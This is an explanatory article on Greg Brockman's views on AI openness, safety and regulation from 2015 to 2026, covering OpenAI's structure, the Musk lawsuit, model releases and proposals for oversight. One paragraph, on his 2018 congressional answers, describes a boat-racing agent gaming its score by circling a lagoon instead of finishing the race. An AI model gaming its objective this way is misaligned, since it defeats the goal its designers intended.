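# Greg Brockman on AI openness, safety and regulation, 2015 to 2025

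## An open nonprofit and its private doubts, 2015 to 2017

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same post at OpenAI when it began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Early on, the laboratory worked out of his apartment in the city's Mission District.

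Over the next ten years Brockman took positions, alone or with colleagues, on openness, safety and regulation, which all divide AI developers. Openness can mean publishing research, releasing code or a model's trained parameters (its "weights"), or letting the public use a system, and a laboratory can do any one of these without the others. Safety concerns how much caution a developer owes the world, and how far it should slow down as a result. Regulation concerns who should set the rules, if anyone should. In 2015 Brockman co-wrote a promise to share research and patents. By 2025 OpenAI kept its leading models closed, and he was giving millions of dollars to political committees that promote AI. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, has since made public Brockman's private notes from 2017, when the founders were deciding whether a nonprofit could do what they wanted.

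### The announcement of December 2015

OpenAI (2015) published its founding announcement on 11 December under the names of Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its research director. The new laboratory would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share its patents, "if any", with the world. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Their commitments were softer than many later retellings suggest, because they did not require publication or promise to release every model. They did not mention regulation. They wrote that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", and their remedy was a leading institution able to put a good outcome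 for all ahead of its own interest.

Copies of the launch announcement differ on whether safety was also a condition of distributing AI. On the day of the launch, Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted the text on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. That copy says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording from OpenAI's own site a day later. OpenAI's current page lacks "safely", but so does The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), which is dated 11 December, the day of the launch. It is therefore unclear when the wording changed or which version came first, and the difference is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its view.

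The founders' emails are firmer evidence that they qualified their openness early. On 20 November 2015 Sam Altman, who would co-chair OpenAI with Musk and later run it, told Musk that the bylaws would require board approval before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published that message during its litigation with Musk.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever went further in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the dangers of open AI. The danger it described was a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI system's abilities. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", according to the trial exhibit reproduced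 by Internal Tech Emails. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", copying Altman and Brockman.

Brockman therefore received both the argument and Musk's assent to it. This does not show that he agreed at the time, but he adopted the argument publicly eight years later, when he co-signed a March post in which OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's message to show that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". (OpenAI later defined AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) People who read the 2015 announcement could not have known that its co-author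 Sutskever expected the sharing to taper off, or that hiring was one of the reasons for the sharing.

The public wording moved in the same direction. On a mission page from when it had 60 full-time staff, probably 2017, OpenAI committed to building safe AGI and spreading "AGI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, which a laboratory can do without releasing its papers or weights.

### Why the founders came to doubt the nonprofit

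Money was a problem from the start. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless. According to the March 2024 post, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Then the estimated cost of AGI rose. In June 2017 Sutskever explained why in an update to Brockman and Musk. Until recently a big computing cluster had let its owner run more experiments, but not larger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. New methods let researchers combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and Sutskever thought nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly. The smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had therefore grown ten to a hundred times. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which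 would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would have to rise exponentially after that, although he believed AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk now thought a nonprofit might not be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed with him. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit combining research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date.

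In August OpenAI's system beat the best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step, and six weeks of bargaining followed. According to OpenAI, Musk asked for a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The founders called this kind of company a "b-corp".

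The talks broke down over control. On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter signed "Greg & Ilya". The two wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They also questioned whether AGI was truly Altman's primary motivation. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control sooner because they had let "the idea of financial return" two or three years away drive their decisions. Nine minutes later Musk told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis relayed that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure".

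OpenAI was a defendant when it chose which of these emails to publish. Even so, they show that in the summer of 2017 all four men were prepared to build a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. That makes it hard to argue that Musk wanted a pure nonprofit while the others schemed for profit. It is harder to tell what Brockman wanted after the talks failed and what he let Musk believe.

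### The journal

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010, typing it on his laptop to think through decisions. It became publicly known in January 2026, when Musk's lawyers, who had obtained hundreds of pages, filed extracts in court. When asked at trial who he had written it for, he answered "Myself", according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* in The Wall Street Journal.

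In an entry from September 2017, while the founders were still negotiating, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". The judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw, quotes these lines. They fit well with the confession in the letter of 20 September.

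OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes the entry of 6 November at length. The entry opens with notes of a conversation in which Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that if they would not be happy in the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He then considered what they could tell Musk, whom they were about to meet. They could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", but they could say that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this" and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He foresaw a "very nasty fight" over any conversion, after which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

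At the meeting, Musk doubted that anyone would give them the sums they needed but encouraged them to try, and Brockman thought the meeting had gone as well as it could have. He also recorded a "realization" that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting to a b-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In the same entry he ranked ways forward, putting a b-corp "w/ appropriate control structure" first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and "us quitting and doing our own thing" third. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit".

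In the November entry, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and noted that more money would not speed up the work at that point. OpenAI therefore had no immediate shortage of computing that would have forced the founders to form a company. But $150 million is roughly what the nonprofit raised from donors in its whole history, and each later year would cost more, so the financial argument for a company was sound as a forecast. It also suited Brockman, who was asking himself how to reach a billion dollars, and the two motives cannot be separated on the evidence of the journal.

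Brockman was more guarded in what he told Musk than in what he wrote to himself. In an email to Musk of 31 January 2018, which OpenAI published, he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", put growing effort into safety ("It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"), offer governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", and keep other laboratories "honest and open" by example. Few documents from these years set out his own views on openness, safety and regulation so plainly. He also wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". This was a shift in emphasis from the 2015 announcement about two years earlier, though not a flat contradiction, since the announcement had allowed for blog posts and code as well as papers. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

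### What Musk, OpenAI and the judge made of it

In the suit he filed in August 2024, Musk accused Brockman and Altman of reassuring him about the nonprofit while secretly planning a company. His lawyers read the November entry as an admission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that after the judge sent the case to trial, Musk's attorney Marc Toberoff said there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

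OpenAI replied on 16 January 2026, accusing Musk of cherry-picking. It said he had asked Brockman and Sutskever in October 2017 to "commit" to the nonprofit on three terms: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. According to OpenAI, the two never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to agree and then form a company later. On this reading, Brockman was deciding not to lie when he wrote the sentence about "a lie". The grammar supports OpenAI, since the lie in that sentence depends on a promise he was resolving not to make. The line about Musk's story being "correctly" one of dishonesty is harder for OpenAI to explain, because Brockman was predicting how the affair would look if they went ahead, and he thought the accusation would be fair. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI's reply did not address the $1 billion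 entry.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not choose between the readings. At a hearing on 7 January she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). In her order the following week she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, who was resisting dismissal, so she was describing what a jury might reasonably conclude and not ruling on what Brockman did.

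### The trial and the verdict

On the eve of the trial in April 2026, Musk's lawyers dropped 24 of their 26 original claims, including fraud, so the jury never had to decide whether there was fraud. They kept breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, reported that Musk wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the for-profit conversion undone, and Altman and Brockman removed. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Lichtenberg that a donor who dislikes how a charity later spends its money generally has no remedy unless someone lied to him when he gave. The journal would have been most relevant to whether someone had lied to Musk.

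Brockman took the stand on 4 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) and the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) say he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* gave a range of $20 billion to $30 billion. He had invested none of his own money and had never paid the $100,000 he once promised to donate. Musk's attorney, Steven Molo, reminded him of the $1 billion entry and asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company after Musk left, and that the nonprofit's stake was worth more than $150 billion, about five times his. Molo asked several times whether his conduct made him "morally bankrupt", and Brockman said he did not think so.

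Brockman maintained that his financial interests came second to the mission. In an earlier deposition, he had conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports that he also testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The known messages support his account if taken literally, since neither "like to continue" nor "try our best" is a promise, but a donor who had just demanded a firm commitment might still have taken them for one. Brockman said that having his journal read aloud was "very painful", but that "there's nothing in there that I'm ashamed of".

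On 18 May the nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. They did not decide whether Brockman and Altman had breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that they also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had helped, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its staff. The finding that Musk knew enough to sue earlier does not show whether he was misled or told the truth in 2017.

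Musk took the verdict to be only about timing. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and the jury's answer had "a substantial amount of evidence" behind it, as Fortune (2026) quoted her saying.

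## The capped-profit company and the move to closed models, 2018 to early 2023

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow as it worked towards AGI. Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee about it on 18 April (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). When Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a podcast, asked about the Charter the following spring, Brockman said that OpenAI had spent about a year compiling it, and that the staff had to agree on their values before anyone could design a company around them (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Greg Brockman*).

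### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without thinking like a person, but it would have enormous commercial value to its owner, so the definition made ownership a pressing question from the start.

OpenAI was now more guarded about openness than Brockman and Sutskever had been in 2015, when they encouraged researchers to publish papers and code and offered to share patents. It committed to "providing public goods" that would help society on the way to AGI, which then included most of its research. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, but also that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had told his co-founders much the same in private in January 2016. OpenAI did not list commercial rivalry among its reasons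 for publishing less, and it made no commitment about code, patents or model weights.

The most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would settle the terms case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. Brockman told Fridman that when several teams are close to the goal, each expects to lose if it takes the slower, safer path, so they all take the fast one. He said OpenAI could ease that pressure by refusing to "leapfrog" a leader, although he thought other serious developers had to make similar commitments. The promise's weakness is that OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close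 it was to AGI.

### Brockman's testimony to Congress

On 26 June 2018 Brockman testified before two subcommittees of the House science committee. In an interview the day before, VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he objected to the reporter's framing of a question about how far off human-level AI was, and discussed the inputs that power AI systems instead. He took the same approach with the committee in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*.

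He named three inputs: algorithms, data and computing power. He argued that data was becoming less of a constraint because new systems could learn from unlabelled text or generate their own examples in simulation. He added that computing power was growing faster than most people realised. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. The usual pace of hardware improvement would have given a 12-fold increase. He expected substantial growth for at least five more years. He did not know whether that would be enough for AGI, and he thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

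Others at the hearing were more confident that AGI was far off. In the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the subcommittee chair Barbara Comstock said AGI was decades away, and Tim Persons, chief scientist of Congress's audit office, called it unlikely for decades "if at all". Persons objected that imitating human intelligence is very hard when nobody has properly defined it. Brockman had no real answer to that, since the growth rate of computing does not show how much computing AGI needs. But he claimed only that nobody could rule AGI out, and the growth rate was good evidence for that. The language models that OpenAI later closed came out of the same growth in computing.

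He said the "core danger" was rapid change, which could leave people in a bad situation before they noticed where they were heading. Machines might pursue goals that their operators had specified badly, malicious people might subvert them, or the economy might grow for its own sake without improving anyone's life. He also warned that a military arms race would push countries to deploy AGI before checking that it was safe. In written answers printed with the U.S. House hearing, he gave an example of a badly specified goal from OpenAI's work. Researchers had trained a system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race quickly. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats.

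Despite these dangers, he asked government only to measure how fast AI was progressing and to lay foundations for international coordination. Measurement would help coordination, because officials who measured AI in one country would want to compare notes with officials elsewhere. He told the committee that this needed no new agency, and suggested that existing ones run competitions and standard tests. He did not ask for rules on developers because, as he told Fridman in 2019, "it's not the time for regulation". He thought existing regulators should oversee uses such as self-driving cars. He accepted that rules for AGI would come, but wanted them to wait until measurement had given people better answers. He warned against smothering "a budding field", but also against trying to "blaze ahead" without involving anyone else.

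When Representative Debbie Lesko asked about espionage, Brockman replied that AI researchers customarily published their work but now had to think about "things that should not be shared". He said that, for the time being, each company decided for itself.

Brockman correctly introduced OpenAI to the committee as a nonprofit. His written testimony did not mention that the founders had looked for another structure the year before, but one passage anticipated the capped-profit structure. He wrote that if AGI produced as much value as "100 Microsofts or more", returns above some level should not belong exclusively to a small group, because the rest of humanity would have shared the risks.

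### How the profit cap worked

Nine months later he and Sutskever turned that idea into a company. On 11 March 2019 they announced OpenAI LP, which they called a "capped-profit" company. It took over most of the nonprofit's staff. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and talent. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

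An investor who put $10 million into that first round could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $3 billion without a cap, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion. If it would have paid $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The cap therefore had no effect until OpenAI had succeeded on a scale that very few companies reach. Brockman told Fridman that the structure was for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and created "astronomical" value. Investors and employees would then do about as well as at "a pretty successful startup". Critics called the high multiple a ploy to encourage exaggerated hopes of returns, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a 2020 news item from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Brockman and Sutskever gave no figure for employees, who had contributed work rather than money. That omission later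 mattered for Brockman's own stake, for which he had paid nothing.

The nonprofit's board kept formal control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Brockman chaired the first board under this arrangement. Sutskever and Altman sat on it with five people from outside the company, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was an investor. When Fridman asked what would stop OpenAI from keeping the power of AGI to itself, Brockman answered "The charter" and explained that the board had a duty to uphold it. These were real constraints, but OpenAI had reserved the right to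 "update our implementation as the world changes".

In *The OpenAI Mission*, posted on Brockman's blog the same day, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the new structure would help raise capital to build safe AGI and spread its benefits. They compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company". Companies already surpass individual human abilities and can do great good, they wrote, but unchecked they also cut down rainforests and sell cigarettes to children. They argued that the work on safety and policy had to come before AGI because powerful systems are hard to change once they are in use, as decades of trying to secure the internet had shown.

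Brockman again compared nonprofits with companies when Fridman asked whether profit got in the way of doing good. He found it much easier to name for-profits that had changed the world than nonprofits. "Just not enough happens" in nonprofits, he said, while in for-profits "too much happens" unless someone sets the guardrails well, and OpenAI was taking a middle course. This argument supports raising money better than it supports the particular guardrails OpenAI chose. He seems to have believed it, but in his journal in 2017 he had also asked himself how he would reach a billion dollars, a motive that appears in neither post.

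### Microsoft's first billion

In March OpenAI said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. On 22 July Brockman, as sole author, announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud provider. The deal gave OpenAI a partner to sell through, and the two companies would build supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

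Brockman presented licensing as a way to fund OpenAI without turning it into a product company. He wrote that OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing and that the obvious way to get it was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would instead license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep models closed, because few customers will pay to license a model that anyone can download for free.

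### GPT-2 and the case for caution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs in response to a prompt. It published a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

Brockman told Fridman that people might use GPT-2 to produce fake news or abusive content, but that science-fiction writers and others might also find it useful. He said the arguments inside OpenAI were evenly balanced. After the announcement, people disagreed about whether OpenAI should have released the model, and each side thought the answer was obvious. Brockman thought this disagreement "almost definitionally" meant that OpenAI was right to hold it back, because in doubtful cases "you should probably default to caution".

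That argument would justify withholding most important models, since people disagree about most important releases. Withholding a model also has drawbacks, above all for researchers who want to study it. A better argument for the decision is that a developer can always release a model later but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Brockman's own stronger argument was that the decision gave AI researchers practice. OpenAI planned to make GPT-2 ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger without knowing what it would get, and he was sure that some future models should not go "into the wild". Computer-security researchers had needed years to agree that they should tell a company about a flaw first and go public if it failed to act. AI researchers had no such custom, and he was glad to start building one with GPT-2, while the stakes were still low.

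Commercial motives explain little about how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-2. OpenAI decided to withhold the full model a month before it announced the capped-profit company, and released it three and a half months after the Microsoft deal, when it had more commercial reason to withhold it.

### Hao's report on secrecy

By then OpenAI was also becoming more secretive about its unfinished work. Karen Hao, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, spent three days at its office and did nearly three dozen interviews for an article published in February 2020. She found that OpenAI's private conduct didn't match its public image, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Hao wrote that competition and the need for funding had eroded the founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. According to *OpenAI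 Under Fire*, the company had kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. Many of Hao's sources spoke only on condition of anonymity.

She also wrote that OpenAI took the Charter seriously enough to tie employees' pay to how well they followed it, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". This could suggest either that the mission still governed the company or that the language of the mission had replaced the openness OpenAI once promised.

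Rao Kambhampati, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers and a past critic of OpenAI, thought the article had the tone of an attack but revealed nothing to justify it. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Hao reported that Altman told staff the article was clearly bad, though not catastrophic, and accepted as fair the criticism that OpenAI's image no longer matched its reality. He defended the change of structure and the greater confidentiality as adaptations that served the mission. He also suggested that OpenAI might present its forthcoming paid service as a strategy for openness.

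### GPT-3 and GPT-4

That service opened in June 2020. It let developers send text to OpenAI's models and receive a reply without having copies of the models. The main attraction was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI was still publishing research, including a long paper on GPT-3 a few weeks earlier, and was gradually giving outsiders access to the model, but it did not release the weights.

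Brockman signed the announcement with his colleagues Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. They openly gave a commercial reason, that revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and added that few organisations could run such large models anyway. Their safety argument was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the service, but could not take back a model it had given away. This was a sound argument, and a more practical form of the case for caution over GPT-2. It also favoured the arrangement that made money, and from this point an outsider could no longer tell which reason was decisive. Only commerce explains the exclusive licence to GPT-3 that Microsoft obtained in September, which gave it a kind of access to the underlying model that OpenAI denied to everyone else.

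Brockman had said in 2019 that building a product would change OpenAI's focus, and OpenAI had now built one. It then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the research closed as well. The technical report covered the model's test results and risks but omitted its size, architecture, training data and training method, and the hardware and computing power behind it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

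In the Charter, OpenAI had prepared the public for secrecy on safety grounds, but not on competitive grounds. A defender could argue that protecting its lead also served the mission, because the Charter said OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. But that argument is hard to reconcile with what Brockman told Fridman in 2019, that if everyone agreed AGI should benefit all, it "shouldn't matter which company builds it". The secrecy also made it harder for outside researchers to check OpenAI's safety claims, just as Brockman and his colleagues were beginning to propose outside oversight of the most powerful systems.

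### Open weights return and the cap ends, 2025

OpenAI partly reversed this in August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. A permissive licence let anyone run, modify or sell them. Brockman told reporters that people could run such models locally, behind their own firewalls. Before the release, OpenAI had trained a version of the larger model for misuse in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Competition now favoured some openness, because Chinese developers were giving away strong models, and Altman had said in January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". OpenAI did not release the training data, and two days later it released GPT-5, its new leading model, without downloadable weights.

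The capped-profit company lasted until October, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, the kind of company Brockman had called a "b-corp" in 2017. Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when it seemed one AGI project might dominate, but not once there were many strong competitors. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's board. It received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and a warrant for more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

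A shareholder whose stake grows 300-fold can now keep the whole gain. Under the 2019 terms, a first-round investor would have owed two thirds of it to the nonprofit. In exchange, the Foundation shares in any growth without waiting for investors to reach their caps. It probably does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. The old terms offered it most if OpenAI built AGI and the value was astronomical, which Brockman told Fridman was the case they were designed for.

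## Calls for oversight, the board crisis and a leave of absence, 2023 to 2024

In 2018 Brockman asked Congress only to measure AI progress, and in 2019 he thought it was too early to regulate AI. He called for more oversight in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model.

### What he asked of governments

In a post on X, Brockman wrote that developers should report "powerful training runs" to governments, and that governments should require "dangerous capability testing". A training run is the long computation that produces a model, so a reporting rule could alert officials to a powerful system before its public release. The tests would check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a weapon or break into computers. He also supported safety standards and some governance of large-scale computing, but wanted the details to "adapt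 over time".

He did not say how large a run would have to be or who would check the tests. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman on AI Safety, Critics Remain Skeptical* called the post generic. It quoted Serge Toarca, chief executive of the software company ParseHub, who asked how OpenAI could make its models' goals match people's intentions when it tested only the models' output.

Brockman, Altman and Sutskever gave a fuller proposal on 22 May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

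They wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking computing and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put it into law. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI system may say. The three also suggested that the leading developers might join a single project run by major governments, or agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year.

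Under the scheme, companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licences and face no audits, because the three thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Speaking alone at a conference that month, Brockman said he had in mind models several large steps further on, not current open-source models or "even necessarily the GPT4s of today", according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023). He wanted the policy in place before anyone built the more advanced models.

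Critics have accused OpenAI and other large developers of seeking rules that only they could afford to follow. Brockman indirectly answered them in a conversation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, when he said that special oversight of the most advanced models should not come at the expense of open source (The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants Frontier AI regulation*). Exempting models below a threshold is a good answer to that charge, but the exemption also covered everything OpenAI was then selling, so the proposal would have placed little burden on the company in the near term. The proposal also gave no figure for the threshold, so nobody could tell when the obligations would start. His support for strict rules on future systems therefore does not by itself contradict his later funding of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many AI regulations, though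 the two are hard to reconcile if those systems now exist.

Eight days after the May post, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Brockman does not appear to have signed it. Altman, Sutskever, Murati and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, are near the top of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), but Brockman is not among the several hundred names displayed there the next day, or in a list from the center dated 2024. Both pages show only part of the full list, so his name could be further down, though that is unlikely for someone of his rank. His absence is poor evidence that he disagreed, since the post he had just co-signed gave "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason to act early.

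### The case for gradual release

Brockman considered gradual release OpenAI's most important safety decision, and dated it to GPT-2. He argued that experts have a poor record of predicting AI. If developers cannot foresee how people will use or misuse a system, they need to find out while it is still weak enough for mistakes to be tolerable. They release it, watch what happens, correct it, and apply the lessons to the next one, while the public and governments get time to adjust. In the April post he called this "early and frequent contact" with reality. He suggested that developers could release a "continuum of incrementally-better AIs" instead of occasional large upgrades, so that each step would be small enough to check against the one before.

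He made the same case at the TED conference that month. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked why there was not a huge risk of "something truly terrible emerging". Brockman replied that this depended on degree, scale and timing, which was one reason it was "so important to deploy incrementally", according to a transcript in The Hammock Papers (2025). He gave the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI had feared people would use mainly for political misinformation. The most common abuse was spam advertising Viagra.

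Anderson also raised the objection that releasing models speeds up competition. He said that ChatGPT had sent Google and Meta scrambling to catch up, and that some critics complained OpenAI was forcing those companies to release products without proper guardrails. Brockman answered that the alternative was to build something very powerful in secret, work out how to make it safe, and then switch it on and hope, and he said he did not know how to carry out that plan. *A great talk for AI noobs according to an AI noob*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes him as preferring regular feedback to a master plan. He also argued that if developers held back, computing power and better algorithms would keep accumulating, and whoever combined them would produce a sudden jump that nobody had prepared for.

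This is a better argument against secrecy than against going slowly. A developer could release weak systems first and still leave longer gaps between them. Brockman had told Fridman in 2019 that developers close to AGI would skip precautions for fear of losing, and a popular product gives rivals more reason to fear losing. Later events support this objection. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) concluded that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the companies' rivalry. Brockman had pointed to the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 as evidence of care. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

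ChatGPT also fits the method less well than Brockman once suggested. He told Macron that its release had started a worldwide conversation about AI safety. But in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said he had seen the launch as a way to test OpenAI's infrastructure before GPT-4, and had not expected people to love the weaker model. The public did get a weaker system first, but by this account safety was not the main reason.

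He still believed in early access in 2026. He told Stratechery that when developers tightly restricted models capable of hacking, defenders lost time they could have spent securing their systems. This is stronger than the argument from public familiarity, because defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar, but it works only if defenders get access first.

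### The board crisis of November 2023

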